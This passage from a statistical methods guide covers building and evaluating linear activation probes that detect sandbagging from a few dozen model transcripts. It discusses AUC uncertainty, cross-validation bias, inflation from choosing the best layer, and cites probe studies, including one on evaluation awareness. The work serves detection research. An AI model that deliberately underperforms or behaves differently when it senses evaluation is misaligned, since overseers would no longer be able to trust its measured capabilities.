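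The steering test by Wu and colleagues largely avoids this problem because it tuned the strength of the edit for each method and concept. For each concept, they tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, chose the best strength using half of the instructions, and scored the outputs for the other half. A language model judged whether the output contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Difference-in-means scored 0.239 out of 2, compared with 0.098 for the logistic probe, even though the two had almost identical detection scores.

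However, neither method steered well. Asking for the concept in a prompt scored 0.894. Gao and colleagues also tested steering with their tuned logistic probe, but they compared it with a method of finding concept directions other than difference-in-means. Their experiment therefore does not show whether tuning would make a logistic probe steer as well as difference-in-means.

A strong effect on the output does not prove that a direction represents the intended property. Marks and Tegmark fitted a difference-in-means probe to nonfactual text, labelled by whether the last word was likely or unlikely. This probe detected truth poorly and did worse than chance on some datasets. Yet on the 13-billion-parameter model its effects were 0.70 for false to true and 0.54 for true to false, larger than those of any logistic-regression probe fitted on true and false statements. This may be because truth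 and likelihood were strongly correlated in the Spanish statements. A sandbagging direction could similarly change a model's answers through a related property, such as confidence.

### How far these tests are from 40 transcripts

None of these comparisons reports a training set of a few dozen examples. Marks and Tegmark trained on 80% of each dataset, which was 1,584 statements for the dataset of the form "x is larger than y". Mallen and colleagues used up to 4,000 examples. Gao and colleagues used 64% of each dataset to fit the probes and another 16% to tune the penalty.

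The benchmark by Wu and colleagues comes closest, with 72 positive and 72 negative texts per concept. But its logistic probe was trained on every token in those texts, with each token given the label of its text. Each example therefore supplied many activations, whereas the researcher in the sandbagging case has one average per transcript. Tokens from the same text are related, so they provide less information than the same number of independent examples, but they can still show how activations vary.

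Gao and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed as they reduced the training data. Their theory predicts that accuracy depends mainly on the ratio of examples to dimensions, which is about 0.01 for 40 transcripts and 4,096 dimensions. The measured accuracy of the tuned probe broadly followed that prediction, with a median rank correlation of 0.86 over 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. The experiment did not include difference-in-means, so it does not show which method loses accuracy faster as the training set shrinks.

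The benefit of tuning the penalty is the hardest result to transfer to a small dataset. With 40 transcripts, setting aside 16% for tuning would provide only about six. Accuracy on six transcripts can take only seven values, so many penalties would tie, and most of the differences between the rest would be due to chance. Cross-validation inside the training set would use the data more efficiently, but the choice of penalty would still depend on only a few dozen labels.

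The methods also differ less in stability than a simple ranking suggests. In the stability test by Gao and colleagues, the median similarity between fits, averaged over layers, was 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the untuned probe. Difference-in-means had a higher average than either, but it and the tuned probe, each at its most stable layer, both had a median similarity that rounded to 1.00.

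### Choosing a probe for 40 transcripts

For detection with 40 transcripts, difference-in-means is a reasonable main probe. It has no penalty to tune, and the measured advantage of logistic regression is small unless there is enough data to choose the penalty well. The evidence for this choice is indirect because it comes partly from the theory of sampling noise and partly from results on larger datasets.

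Logistic regression is still worth fitting as a second probe, because it may correct for noise that many dimensions share. The researcher should set a fairly strong penalty in advance instead of accepting the software's default. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent standardised dimensions, setting C to 0.001 would lower the probability the probe gives to each training transcript's label from 99.8% to about 74%. Real activations vary along fewer directions, so the same C may have a different effect.

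Comparing the two directions can show whether the methods rely on different features, but the researcher should first express both in the same coordinates. In an earlier example, the class averages differed by 2 on a dimension with a standard deviation of 4 and by 1 on another with a standard deviation of 0.5. Difference-in-means gives raw weights of (2, 1). Logistic regression with a very strong penalty on standardised data gives raw weights proportional to about (0.12, 2), once the standard deviations include the gap between the classes. The cosine between these directions is 0.5, even though both come from the same two averages. Standardising the data before fitting either probe and comparing the standardised weights would remove this difference.

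Both probes use the same 40 transcripts, so they share the same sampling noise and any confound in the data. A high cosine between their directions is therefore not evidence that they have found sandbagging. In the example with 4,096 equally noisy dimensions, the two directions are nearly the same even though both are far from the true direction.

A low cosine in the same coordinates is more informative, because it suggests that activations vary much more along some directions than others, or that many dimensions vary together, and that logistic regression is adjusting for this. The researcher can rank the held-out transcripts by each probe's score and read those whose ranks differ most. If difference-in-means gives high scores to all the short answers and logistic regression does not, length is probably adding noise to the difference-in-means probe. The researcher should check that the adjustment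 still helps on a different set of questions.

Neither method consistently generalised better in the published tests, so if the probe has to work in a new setting, a few labelled transcripts from that setting would be more useful than comparing the methods again on the original 40. For steering, the researcher should use difference-in-means and tune the strength of the edit on separate prompts.

The researcher should choose the main probe before seeing any held-out scores and report the results of both probes. Choosing the higher of two AUCs afterwards makes the result look better than it is, and a gap of a few points is too small to interpret with 40 transcripts.

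## What a cross-validated AUC from a few dozen examples says

A gap of a few points between two probes is hard to interpret because a different set of 40 transcripts could easily have changed either AUC by 0.1. This uncertainty depends on the number of transcripts and on how the researcher combines scores from different folds. One common method can push a useless probe's AUC well below 0.5.

### Counting pairs

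The AUC is the share of positive-negative pairs in the right order, and ranks give it faster than checking every pair. Sort all the scores from lowest to highest and add up the ranks of the positives to get R. Then, with n₊ positives and n₋ negatives,

AUC = (R − n₊(n₊ + 1)/2) / (n₊n₋)

In the earlier example with six transcripts, the positives scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and the negatives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The positives have ranks 6, 4 and 3, so R is 13 and the AUC is (13 − 6)/9 = 0.78, as before.

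Twenty sandbagging and 20 honest transcripts form 400 pairs, but each fold in five-fold cross-validation contains only four of each, or 16 pairs. The AUC of one fold therefore moves in steps of 1/16 = 0.0625, and a single swapped pair can change it from 0.75 to 0.69. Across all five folds, the same probe scores both transcripts in 80 pairs. The other 320 pairs compare scores from two different probes.

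### The standard error with 20 transcripts per class

The 400 pairs are not independent, since one honest transcript with an unusually high score can spoil 20 of them at once. Hanley and McNeil published a standard error in 1982 that allows for this. With A for the AUC,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

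For an AUC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625. With 20 transcripts per class,

SE² = (0.1875 + 19 × 0.0375 + 19 × 0.0804)/400 = 0.00607

so the standard error is 0.078. The 95% interval is 0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.078, or about 0.60 to 0.90. About 31 independent comparisons would give the same precision as these 400 overlapping ones.

For a useless probe, A is 0.5 and the formula reduces to

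SE = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1)/(12n₊n₋))

which is 0.092 here. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore needs an AUC of at least 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.092 = 0.68.

| Transcripts per class | Pairs | Standard error at AUC 0.75 | 95% interval at AUC 0.75 | Standard error at chance | AUC needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.112 | 0.53 to 0.97 | 0.132 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.078 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.092 | 0.68 |
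| 50 | 2,500 | 0.049 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.058 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.041 | 0.58 |

Halving the standard error takes about four times as many transcripts. Adding only negatives helps much less. With 20 positives, increasing the negatives from 20 to 2,000 lowers the standard error at an AUC of 0.75 only from 0.078 to 0.064.

The interval is also unreliable near a perfect score. An AUC of 0.95 with 20 examples per class has a standard error of 0.036, which gives an impossible upper limit of 1.02. At an AUC of 1, the formula gives a standard error of zero. For high scores, the researcher can calculate the interval on the log odds, log(A/(1 − A)), where the standard error is SE/(A(1 − A)), and then convert the limits back to AUCs. For an AUC of 0.95, this gives 0.81 to 0.99. A perfect score still needs another method because its log odds are infinite.

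### Why cross-validation adds to the uncertainty

The Hanley-McNeil formula assumes one fixed probe scores fresh, independent transcripts. Five-fold cross-validation instead uses five probes, and the training sets of any two share 24 of their 32 transcripts. Each transcript also helps fit the probes that score the other folds.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, analysed what this does to an average error over n examples in folds of size m. Its variance has three parts:

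variance = σ²/n + ((m − 1)/n)ω + ((n − m)/n)γ

σ² is the variance of a single example's error, ω is the covariance between two errors in the same fold, and γ is the covariance between two errors in different folds. With 40 transcripts in folds of eight, the variance of the mean error is 0.025σ² + 0.175ω + 0.8γ. The usual calculation keeps only the σ² term, but γ has 32 times the weight of σ², so even a small covariance between folds matters.

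The earlier example with 4,096 equally noisy dimensions shows how such a covariance arises. Suppose there is no signal and the researcher uses difference-in-means. If two sandbagging transcripts in different folds happen to have similar activations, each raises the other's held-out score, and if they happen to be dissimilar, each lowers it, so every chance resemblance counts twice. If we define the error as the score, with its sign reversed for positives, errors in different folds have a correlation of 1/32, while errors in the same fold are uncorrelated. The third part is then 0.8 × σ²/32 = 0.025σ², the same size as the first, so the variance doubles.

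The AUC depends on the same scores, so its standard error grows by a factor of nearly √2, from 0.092 to about 0.13. A two-sided 5% test would then need an AUC of about 0.75 instead of 0.68. With the usual threshold, a useless probe would give a "significant" result in either direction about 16% of the time.

The extra variance is hard to estimate from the cross-validation results. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimator based on the cross-validation errors is unbiased for every distribution. If μ is the average error, the squared errors average σ² + μ², products of two errors in the same fold average ω + μ², and products across folds average γ + μ². To match the true variance, an estimator would have to give these averages weights of 1/40, 7/40 and 32/40. These weights add up to one, but the μ² terms cancel only if the weights add up to zero. Repeating cross-validation with new folds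 doesn't solve the problem, because it reuses the same 40 transcripts.

In a 2003 version of the work, Bengio and Grandvalet simulated ten-fold cross-validation for a regression with 30 input variables. When the sample was small, the covariance between folds contributed heavily to the variance of the cross-validation estimate. When the data contained outliers, this covariance contributed about as much as the variance of individual test errors (σ²), even with 20 examples per parameter.

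The usual formulas, which ignore the dependence between folds, do better in some settings. In *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance*, Yousef (2019) found that they worked better than the more principled alternative he had developed, in simulations with 10 to 60 examples per class. He had expected their standard errors to be too small for the AUC as well. His data had only two or four dimensions, so the classifiers from different folds were probably much more alike than probes fitted in 4,096 dimensions would be. For the sandbagging probe, it is safer to treat 0.60 to 0.90 as the narrowest interval the data could justify.

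### Pooling scores and averaging folds

Two methods are common for getting one AUC from five folds. *Pooling* combines all 40 held-out scores and compares all 400 positive-negative pairs. *Averaging* calculates an AUC in each fold and takes the mean, so it uses only the 80 pairs within folds.

Pooling requires scores from different probes to be comparable. They may not be, because a probe's offset usually depends on the share of positives in its training data. If a fold contains many positives, fewer remain for training, and the probe gives that whole fold lower scores. Folds with many negatives get higher scores for the same reason. As a result, positives rank too low in the pooled list.

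The effect is most extreme in leave-one-out cross-validation, where every transcript is its own fold. Suppose a probe has found no signal in a set of 20 positive and 20 negative transcripts, and gives each held-out transcript a probability equal to the share of positives in its training data. Holding out a positive leaves 19 positives among the other 39 transcripts, so it scores 19/39 = 0.487, while a held-out negative scores 20/39 = 0.513. Every positive therefore scores below every negative, and the pooled AUC is zero.

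Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, measured this bias in the kinds of classifiers biologists use on gene-activity data. On simulated random data with no difference between the classes, ten-fold cross-validation gave pooled AUCs below 0.3, while averaging the AUCs from each fold gave the expected 0.5. In one comparison of support vector machines, pooling with ordinary folds also reversed the ranking of two of them for most class proportions.

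The bias disappears if the number of positives and the number of negatives each stay the same across training sets. Five folds, each with four sandbagging and four honest transcripts, meet this condition. Keeping all transcripts of one question in the same fold, as the labelling stage may require, can easily upset this balance. Parker and colleagues suggest removing a few random training examples to keep the class counts constant across folds.

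They also found that classifiers that assign each case to the nearer class average, as difference-in-means does with its halfway threshold, avoid the bias because they do not use class proportions. Their simulation had only ten dimensions, and the result does not hold in 4,096. The smaller class's average is noisier, which moves the halfway threshold in favour of the larger class. If the researcher subtracts that threshold from each score in leave-one-out cross-validation, a useless probe has an expected AUC of about 0.36. Centring the activations on the average of all training transcripts instead avoids this problem.

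Logistic regression can be worse. With C = 0.001, a fairly strong penalty, and no signal in the 4,096-dimensional example, the offset shifts the held-out positives down by about 0.06 and the negatives up by the same amount. The scores otherwise vary by only about 0.10, so the expected leave-one-out AUC is about 0.20. In *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, however, Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018) found that the bias of ridge regression disappeared when they went from 10 features to 1,000, with 30 cases. That result may depend on whether the software penalises the offset, since the calculation here assumes that it does not.

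A stronger penalty makes the scores vary less, so the same shift in the offset lowers the pooled AUC more. *Leave-one-out crossvalidation favors inaccurate estimators*, a set of slides from the Section for Clinical Biometrics, also reports simulations in which the bias was larger for methods with less variance. A researcher who used pooled leave-one-out AUCs to choose the penalty would therefore tend to choose one that is too weak.

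Even with balanced folds, pooling has a smaller problem. Each probe has its own offset and scale, which adds noise to comparisons across folds and pulls the AUC towards 0.5. Averaging the folds' AUCs avoids this, but each one comes from so few pairs that the average can be unstable. Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds and averaging again removes only the noise from the choice of folds. When Parker and colleagues repeated cross-validation ten times, the standard deviation fell only moderately, because most of the variation came from the sample itself.

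### Holding out one pair at a time

In *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques*, Airola, Pahikkala and colleagues (2011) proposed *leave-pair-out* cross-validation, which combines the advantages of pooling and averaging. The researcher sets aside one positive and one negative transcript, fits the probe on the other 38, and checks whether the positive one scores higher. The AUC is the fraction of all 400 pairs in which it does. Both scores in each comparison come from the same probe, and every training set has 19 transcripts of each class.

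In their simulations, leave-pair-out was almost unbiased and varied no more than the best alternatives. It also leaves more data for training. In the 4,096-dimensional example with class means 4 standard deviations apart, the expected AUC is 0.704 under leave-pair-out and 0.689 under five-fold cross-validation, compared with 0.708 for a probe fitted on all 40 transcripts.

The main drawback is the extra computation, since the method needs 400 fits instead of five. This hardly matters for difference-in-means, but logistic regression can become slow if the researcher also tunes the penalty inside each training set. Trying seven penalties in five inner folds would take 35 fits per pair, or 14,000 in all. Airola and colleagues note that fast algorithms exist for regularised least squares, which makes it a convenient substitute.

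Leave-pair-out also doesn't rank all the transcripts together, so it can't provide a receiver operating characteristic curve or show which transcripts the probe ranks wrongly. Montoya Perez and colleagues solve this by also holding out pairs from the same class, for a total of 780 fits. Each transcript's score is the number of pairs in which the probe ranks it higher, as in a round-robin tournament. In their tests with ridge regression, the AUC from these scores was about as reliable as the one from leave-pair-out.

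The uncertainty remains about as large as before, because the method adds no information to the 40 transcripts. The researcher still has to keep related transcripts together. Removing the other versions of a held-out question from the training set may unbalance the classes again.

### What an AUC below 0.5 means

If a probe has no predictive power, its AUC will fall below 0.5 about half the time. With a standard error of 0.13, it will fall below 0.4 about one time in five. An AUC of 0.42 from 40 transcripts is therefore an ordinary chance result.

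A much lower score, such as 0.2, usually points to a problem in the analysis. The first things to check are pooling across unbalanced folds and labels swapped between fitting and scoring. Parker and colleagues recommend running the same procedure many times on shuffled labels. The average AUC should be 0.5, and a clear departure from that means the procedure is biased.

Matching the classes can also cause scores below chance. Suppose three sandbagging answers have 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and three honest answers have the same lengths. A classifier that uses only length should learn nothing from them. But if the researcher holds out the sandbagging answer with 300 tokens and the honest one with 100, the remaining sandbagging answers average 150 tokens and the honest ones 250. The classifier learns that shorter answers indicate sandbagging, and gets the held-out pair wrong. The same happens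 with all six pairs of unequal length. The other three pairs are ties, which count as half, so the leave-pair-out AUC is 1.5/9 = 0.17.

This happens because the two parts of a matched set must balance each other, so any difference in the training part implies the opposite difference in the held-out part. Matching a single feature will probably have little effect on a probe with 4,096 dimensions, but it can have a large effect on a length baseline. A baseline of 0.17 would then be evidence of good matching.

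If a probe has a cross-validated AUC of 0.3, reversing its sign uses the held-out labels, because its direction was already fitted to the training labels. The reversal therefore does not produce a detector with an AUC of 0.7. A reversal would mean more if a probe fitted on one dataset scored far below 0.5 on a separate, large one. That would suggest that the activations contain a feature related to the label in opposite ways in the two datasets.

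### Perfect training scores and wide test intervals

*Intention Collapse* (Vera, 2026) tested whether a logistic-regression probe could predict if a language model would answer a question correctly, using activations from just before the first word of the answer. Correctness is a different kind of property from sandbagging, but the test sets were about the same size as the one in the running example. Each combination of model, benchmark and prompt had 200 questions, split into 120 for fitting, 40 for choosing the penalty and 40 for testing. The probes used tens of thousands of features.

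The table below shows five of the 18 probes he reports. "Direct" means a prompt for an answer alone, and "step by step" means a prompt for reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Benchmark | Prompt | Training AUC | Test AUC | 95% interval | Shuffled training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | Direct | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.37 to 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Challenge (multiple choice) | Direct | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.53 |
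| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | Step by step | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.32 to 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice mathematics) | Step by step | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.30 to 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | Direct | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.91 | 0.56 |

The training AUC was at least 0.95 for all 18 probes, as expected with so many more features than questions, while the test AUC ranged from 0.46 to 0.86.

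The interval in the first row, 0.37 to 0.79, is consistent with a useless probe, a fairly good one, or one that tends to score incorrect answers above correct ones. It may still be too narrow. Mistral answered only 11% of these questions correctly, so the 40 test questions probably included four or five correct answers. With five positives and 35 negatives, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives an interval of about 0.29 to 0.85. Vera calculated his intervals by bootstrap, which resamples the test questions with replacement, and so few correct answers are not enough to show how much correct answers vary.

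Some of the probes do appear to have found a signal. Vera could calculate an interval for 17 of the 18, and six of those intervals lie entirely above 0.5, when chance alone would rarely produce more than one or two. For Mistral on ARC-Challenge, even the lower limit is 0.75. The intervals come from separate test questions, which avoids the dependence between folds but means that 80 of the 200 questions were not used for fitting.

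### Comparing two probes on the same transcripts

Suppose a logistic-regression probe has an AUC of 0.75 on the 40 transcripts and difference-in-means has 0.70. The two separate intervals overlap almost completely, but this does not settle whether one probe is better. Both probes scored the same transcripts, so an unusually difficult transcript will tend to lower both AUCs. The standard error of the difference is

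√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two AUCs over repeated samples. If both standard errors are 0.078 and r is zero, the standard error of the difference is 0.110, and the gap would have to reach 0.22 to be significant. If r is 0.9, the standard error is 0.035 and a gap of 0.07 is enough.

Using the same folds for both probes removes the variation that comes from different splits, which is why Bengio and Grandvalet recommend this kind of matched comparison. The same method works for comparing a probe with a text or length baseline.

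Only the pairs on which the probes disagree contribute to the gap in AUC. Suppose logistic regression alone is right on 40 of the 400 pairs and difference-in-means alone is right on 20. The gap is then (40 − 20)/400 = 0.05. Many of these 60 pairs share a transcript, so they are not independent. A coin-flip test would treat them as independent and give a misleading p-value of about 0.01.

A method that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988 treats the transcripts as the units instead:

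1. For each sandbagging transcript, calculate the share of honest transcripts that it outscores under each probe, and subtract one share from the other.
2. For each honest transcript, do the same with the share of sandbagging transcripts that outscore it.
3. Divide the variance of the differences in each class by the number of transcripts in that class, and add the two results to get the squared standard error.

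If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.12 in both classes, the standard error is √(0.0144/20 + 0.0144/20) = 0.038. The 95% interval for the gap is then −0.02 to 0.12, and the p-value is about 0.19 instead of 0.01.

This calculation also treats the probes as fixed, so the true interval is probably wider. Bengio and Grandvalet's proof covers matched differences too, so no unbiased correction for refitting the probes exists here either. The data are compatible both with no difference between the probes and with a lead of more than ten points for logistic regression.

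## How choosing the layer and settings inflates the score

The standard errors for a cross-validated AUC apply to a single probe chosen in advance. Researchers often fit a probe at every layer, try several token positions and penalties, and report the highest score. That score is partly due to chance, because the winning probe is likely to be one whose AUC was overestimated.

### The best of many useless probes

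Suppose the activations contain no trace of sandbagging, so every probe has a true AUC of 0.5. With 20 transcripts per class, the measured AUC has a standard error of 0.092. If the researcher tries 32 layers with independent errors, the highest of the 32 scores is on average 2.07 standard errors above 0.5:

0.5 + 2.07 × 0.092 = 0.69

With eight layers the multiplier is 1.42, and the best score averages 0.63. A single probe needs an AUC of 0.68 to be significant in a two-sided test. The chance that at least one of the 32 useless probes reaches 0.68 is 1 − 0.975³², or 56%.

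Other choices multiply the number of candidates. With 32 layers, three ways of choosing tokens and five penalties, there are 480. The table assumes that all the errors are independent. Its third column uses the standard error of 0.13 from cross-validation in the example with 4,096 equally noisy dimensions. The last column gives the AUC that the best candidate would need for p < 0.05 in a one-sided test.

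| Candidates | Average best AUC, standard error 0.092 | Average best AUC, standard error 0.13 | AUC needed, standard error 0.092 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 32 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 480 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

In a real model, neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If the errors of any two layers had a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier would shrink to √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.45 times its value for independent layers, and the best of 32 scores would average 0.59. The true inflation therefore lies between zero, as for a single layer, and 0.19, as for 32 independent layers. Scores for neighbouring penalties are usually even more alike, so trying five penalties adds much less inflation than trying five times as many layers.

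A confidence interval around the best layer's score does not correct for the inflation that comes from choosing the highest-scoring layer. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call software tools, plots an interval for every layer and warns that they do not account for this choice. It chose the layer using one set of responses and did not use the final test data to make that choice.

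### Nested cross-validation

*Nested cross-validation* gives an honest score for the whole procedure, including the search. With 40 transcripts, 32 layers and five penalties, it works like this:

1. Divide the transcripts into five outer folds, each with four sandbagging and four honest transcripts.
2. Set one outer fold aside. Divide the other 32 transcripts into four inner folds.
3. Use the inner folds to calculate a cross-validated AUC for each of the 160 combinations of layer and penalty.
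4. Take the combination with the highest inner AUC and refit that probe on all 32 transcripts.
5. Score the eight transcripts in the outer fold once, with that probe only.
6. Repeat for the other four outer folds and average the five AUCs.

If there is no signal, the inner AUC of the winning combination will still be too high, but the outer AUC will average 0.5. As in ordinary cross-validation, standardising must use only the training part each time. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) provides scikit-learn code that ensures this by putting the steps into a single pipeline.

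The five outer folds may select different layers, whose scores can have very different scales. This is another reason to average the AUCs instead of pooling the scores. The average AUC describes the search procedure, not a particular probe. To get a probe for later use, the researcher runs the search once more on all 40 transcripts.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tests whether activations at the end of a programming prompt predict if Qwen3-4B's code will pass its tests. Di Cicco had 444 tasks, eight layers and five penalties. In each of 50 random splits, he chose the layer and penalty by five-fold cross-validation within the training part. He chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, and every layer at least twice. The average AUC on the held-out parts was 0.881.

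The choice of layer made little difference here, as average cross-validated AUC ranged only from 0.873 to 0.878 across layers. Di Cicco gives a 95% interval of ±0.008, but this appears to reflect only the variation between splits, which all reuse the same 444 tasks. With 178 passes and 266 failures, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives an interval of about ±0.035.

Other evidence that selection does little harm, from *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), is weaker than it looks. The paper compared nested with ordinary cross-validation for probes restricted to a few dimensions, and concludes that tuning did not inflate its scores. The nested and ordinary AUCs were 0.905 and 0.910 for Qwen2-7B, and 0.788 and 0.761 for GPT-2-Large. But the ordinary scores came from probes fixed at eight dimensions, not from the best setting in a search, so the comparison does not measure how much reporting the best setting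 would have raised the scores.

Nested cross-validation removes the bias, but the score is still uncertain. Because each choice is based on only 32 transcripts, the search may also pick a worse layer than the researcher would have picked without seeing the scores.

### A permutation test that repeats the search

Nested cross-validation estimates how well the procedure works. To find out whether the best layer's score could have arisen by chance, the researcher can repeat the search on shuffled labels:

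1. Calculate the cross-validated AUC at every layer and record the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the labels, and use the same shuffled labels at every layer.
3. Repeat the entire search, refitting every probe and choosing any penalty anew, and record the highest AUC.
4. Do this B times, then calculate p = (1 + number of shuffles with a highest AUC of at least T)/(1 + B).

Suppose the best of 32 layers has an AUC of 0.74. For one layer chosen in advance, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.005. If the best layer's AUC is 0.74 or higher in 135 of 999 shuffles, as would be typical for independent layers, the p-value is 136/1,000, or about 0.14. Fewer shuffles will reach 0.74 when layers are correlated, and the test accounts for this because every layer receives the same shuffled labels. It also accounts for the dependence between folds, which the usual standard error leaves out.

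Each shuffle should keep the folds balanced, for example by shuffling labels only within folds. Otherwise, the bias from pooling could lower the shuffled AUCs and make the real AUC look better than it is.

With five folds, 32 layers and 999 shuffles, the test requires 160,000 fits even with a fixed penalty. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes a faster method for ridge regression, which predicts labels coded as +1 and −1 by least squares with a ridge penalty. The held-out scores are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so the researcher can calculate that matrix once per layer and then do one multiplication per shuffle. This works only if the penalty does not depend on the labels. A search over five penalties would need five matrices per layer.

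Braun looked for signs that a model had seen benchmark questions during training. In simulations with no such effect, a bootstrap that resampled the questions but kept the fitted probe gave false positives up to 9% of the time. A permutation test that refitted the probe gave false positives about 2% of the time, against a nominal rate of 5%.

Any other quantity estimated from the data needs the same care. In an audit of a real model, Braun first obtained p = 0.0075 with a test that treated his estimated correction for surface differences between the texts as exact. Including the uncertainty in that correction raised the p-value to 0.0745.

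### Keeping related transcripts in one fold

Transcripts that share a question, prompt or scenario have similar activations whatever the model is doing. If some are in the training set and others in the held-out fold, the probe can predict the held-out labels from this shared content instead of the behaviour.

Suppose there are four questions, A to D, each in two versions. The model sandbags on both versions of A and B and answers both versions of C and D honestly. The activations represent only the question, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0), C is (0, 0, 1, 0) and D is (0, 0, 0, 1). If the researcher trains on one version of each question and tests on the other, difference-in-means gives weights of (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The held-out versions of A and B score 0.5, those of C and D score −0.5, and the AUC is 1.0. If both versions of A and C are held out instead, the weights are (0,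 1, 0, −1). Every held-out version then scores zero and the AUC is 0.5, which is correct because the probe detects only the question, not sandbagging.

Splitting matched pairs across folds can lower the score instead of inflating it, and hide a real signal. Suppose the model answers questions A and B, each once honestly and once while sandbagging, and the researcher trains on the honest A and the sandbagging B. The probe learns to label A honest and B sandbagging, so it gets both held-out transcripts wrong, for an AUC of zero. Keeping each pair in the same fold gives an AUC of 0.5 in this example.

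The inner folds of nested cross-validation need the same grouping as the outer folds. If related transcripts are split across inner folds, the search may favour settings that help the probe recognise questions, such as a weak penalty. This doesn't inflate the outer score, but it can produce a worse probe. Scikit-learn's StratifiedGroupKFold keeps each group in one fold and balances the classes as far as possible.

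Shuffling the labels also has to preserve the group structure. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which probes how a model relates evidence to causal questions, remapped the labels separately within each scenario in every permutation. In the test where it tuned the penalty, it also repeated the tuning for every permutation. For 20 matched pairs, the equivalent is to flip a coin for each pair and swap its two labels on heads. If all versions of a question have the same label, the shuffle should reassign labels by question, so that the versions still share one. Ten questions with five in each class allow only 252 arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.004, however many transcripts there are.

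In some published tests, grouping made little difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) probed for errors in worked solutions and found that AUCs with and without grouping differed by at most 0.003 for all five models. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained models to give correct or incorrect answers and grouped the activations by question. The AUC fell by less than 0.007 for most models and by no more than 0.019 for any. But the probes in both studies were close to perfect, so a leak could hardly have raised their scores. It could raise the score much more for a weak signal in 40 transcripts.

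### How three studies chose their probes

In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) fitted probes that distinguish vulnerable Python functions from their repaired versions. He searched over layers, four ways of combining tokens and three penalties. Searching every layer of a 32-layer model would cover 384 combinations. He kept each software project's functions in a single fold and used a separate test set of 152 functions from other projects.

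| Model | Chosen layer | Cross-validated AUC | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 11 | 0.841 | 0.846 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 21 | 0.838 | 0.821 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 7 | 0.831 | 0.844 |
| Devstral-Small | 21 | 0.846 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 0.846 | 0.787 |

The average AUC fell from 0.840 in cross-validation to 0.814 on the test set. The two models with the highest cross-validated AUC had the largest drops, as selection would produce. However, AUC on a test set of this size has a standard error of about 0.036, and all five models were tested on the same functions, so the drops could also be due to chance or to harder projects in the test set. The search chose the strongest of the three penalties for every model, which suggests that stronger ones were worth trying.

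Nguyen and colleagues chose their evaluation-awareness probes from a larger search, with less separation between selection and testing. They fitted difference-in-means probes on six datasets at each of 80 layers, 480 in total. For each dataset, they kept the layer with the highest AUC on one benchmark, part of the Situational Awareness Dataset. The six selected probes had AUCs between 0.642 and 0.829 on that same benchmark. Their main experiments used the probe from layer 23, which had an AUC of 0.816.

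Nguyen and colleagues drew the random direction for their control from a Gaussian distribution that matched the probe's statistics, and applied it at the same layer. Its near-chance AUC shows that an arbitrary direction at that layer does not separate the prompts, but they did not search for the best random direction. A fairer control would draw random directions at all 80 layers, keep the best, and repeat this many times. With only 40 transcripts, the best of 480 independent useless probes would have an AUC of about 0.78, close to their 0.816. However, they also tested the six probes on other datasets, and the layer-23 probe generalised best, which luck on the first benchmark would not explain.

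Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, set rules for choosing settings at different sample sizes. They tested probes on 113 datasets and tried ten settings for each type of probe, including ten penalties for logistic regression. The rules depend on the number of training examples:

| Training examples | How they chose the setting |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | Highest AUC on the training examples |
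| 4 to 12 | Cross-validation that holds out two examples at a time |
| 13 to 128 | Six-fold cross-validation |
| More than 128 | One split, with 80% for training and 20% for validation |

With three examples, the rule gives little basis for choosing a penalty, because nearly all of them will give a training AUC of 1. For forty transcripts, the rule would use six-fold cross-validation, which leaves only 9 to 12 positive-negative pairs in each fold for choosing the penalty.

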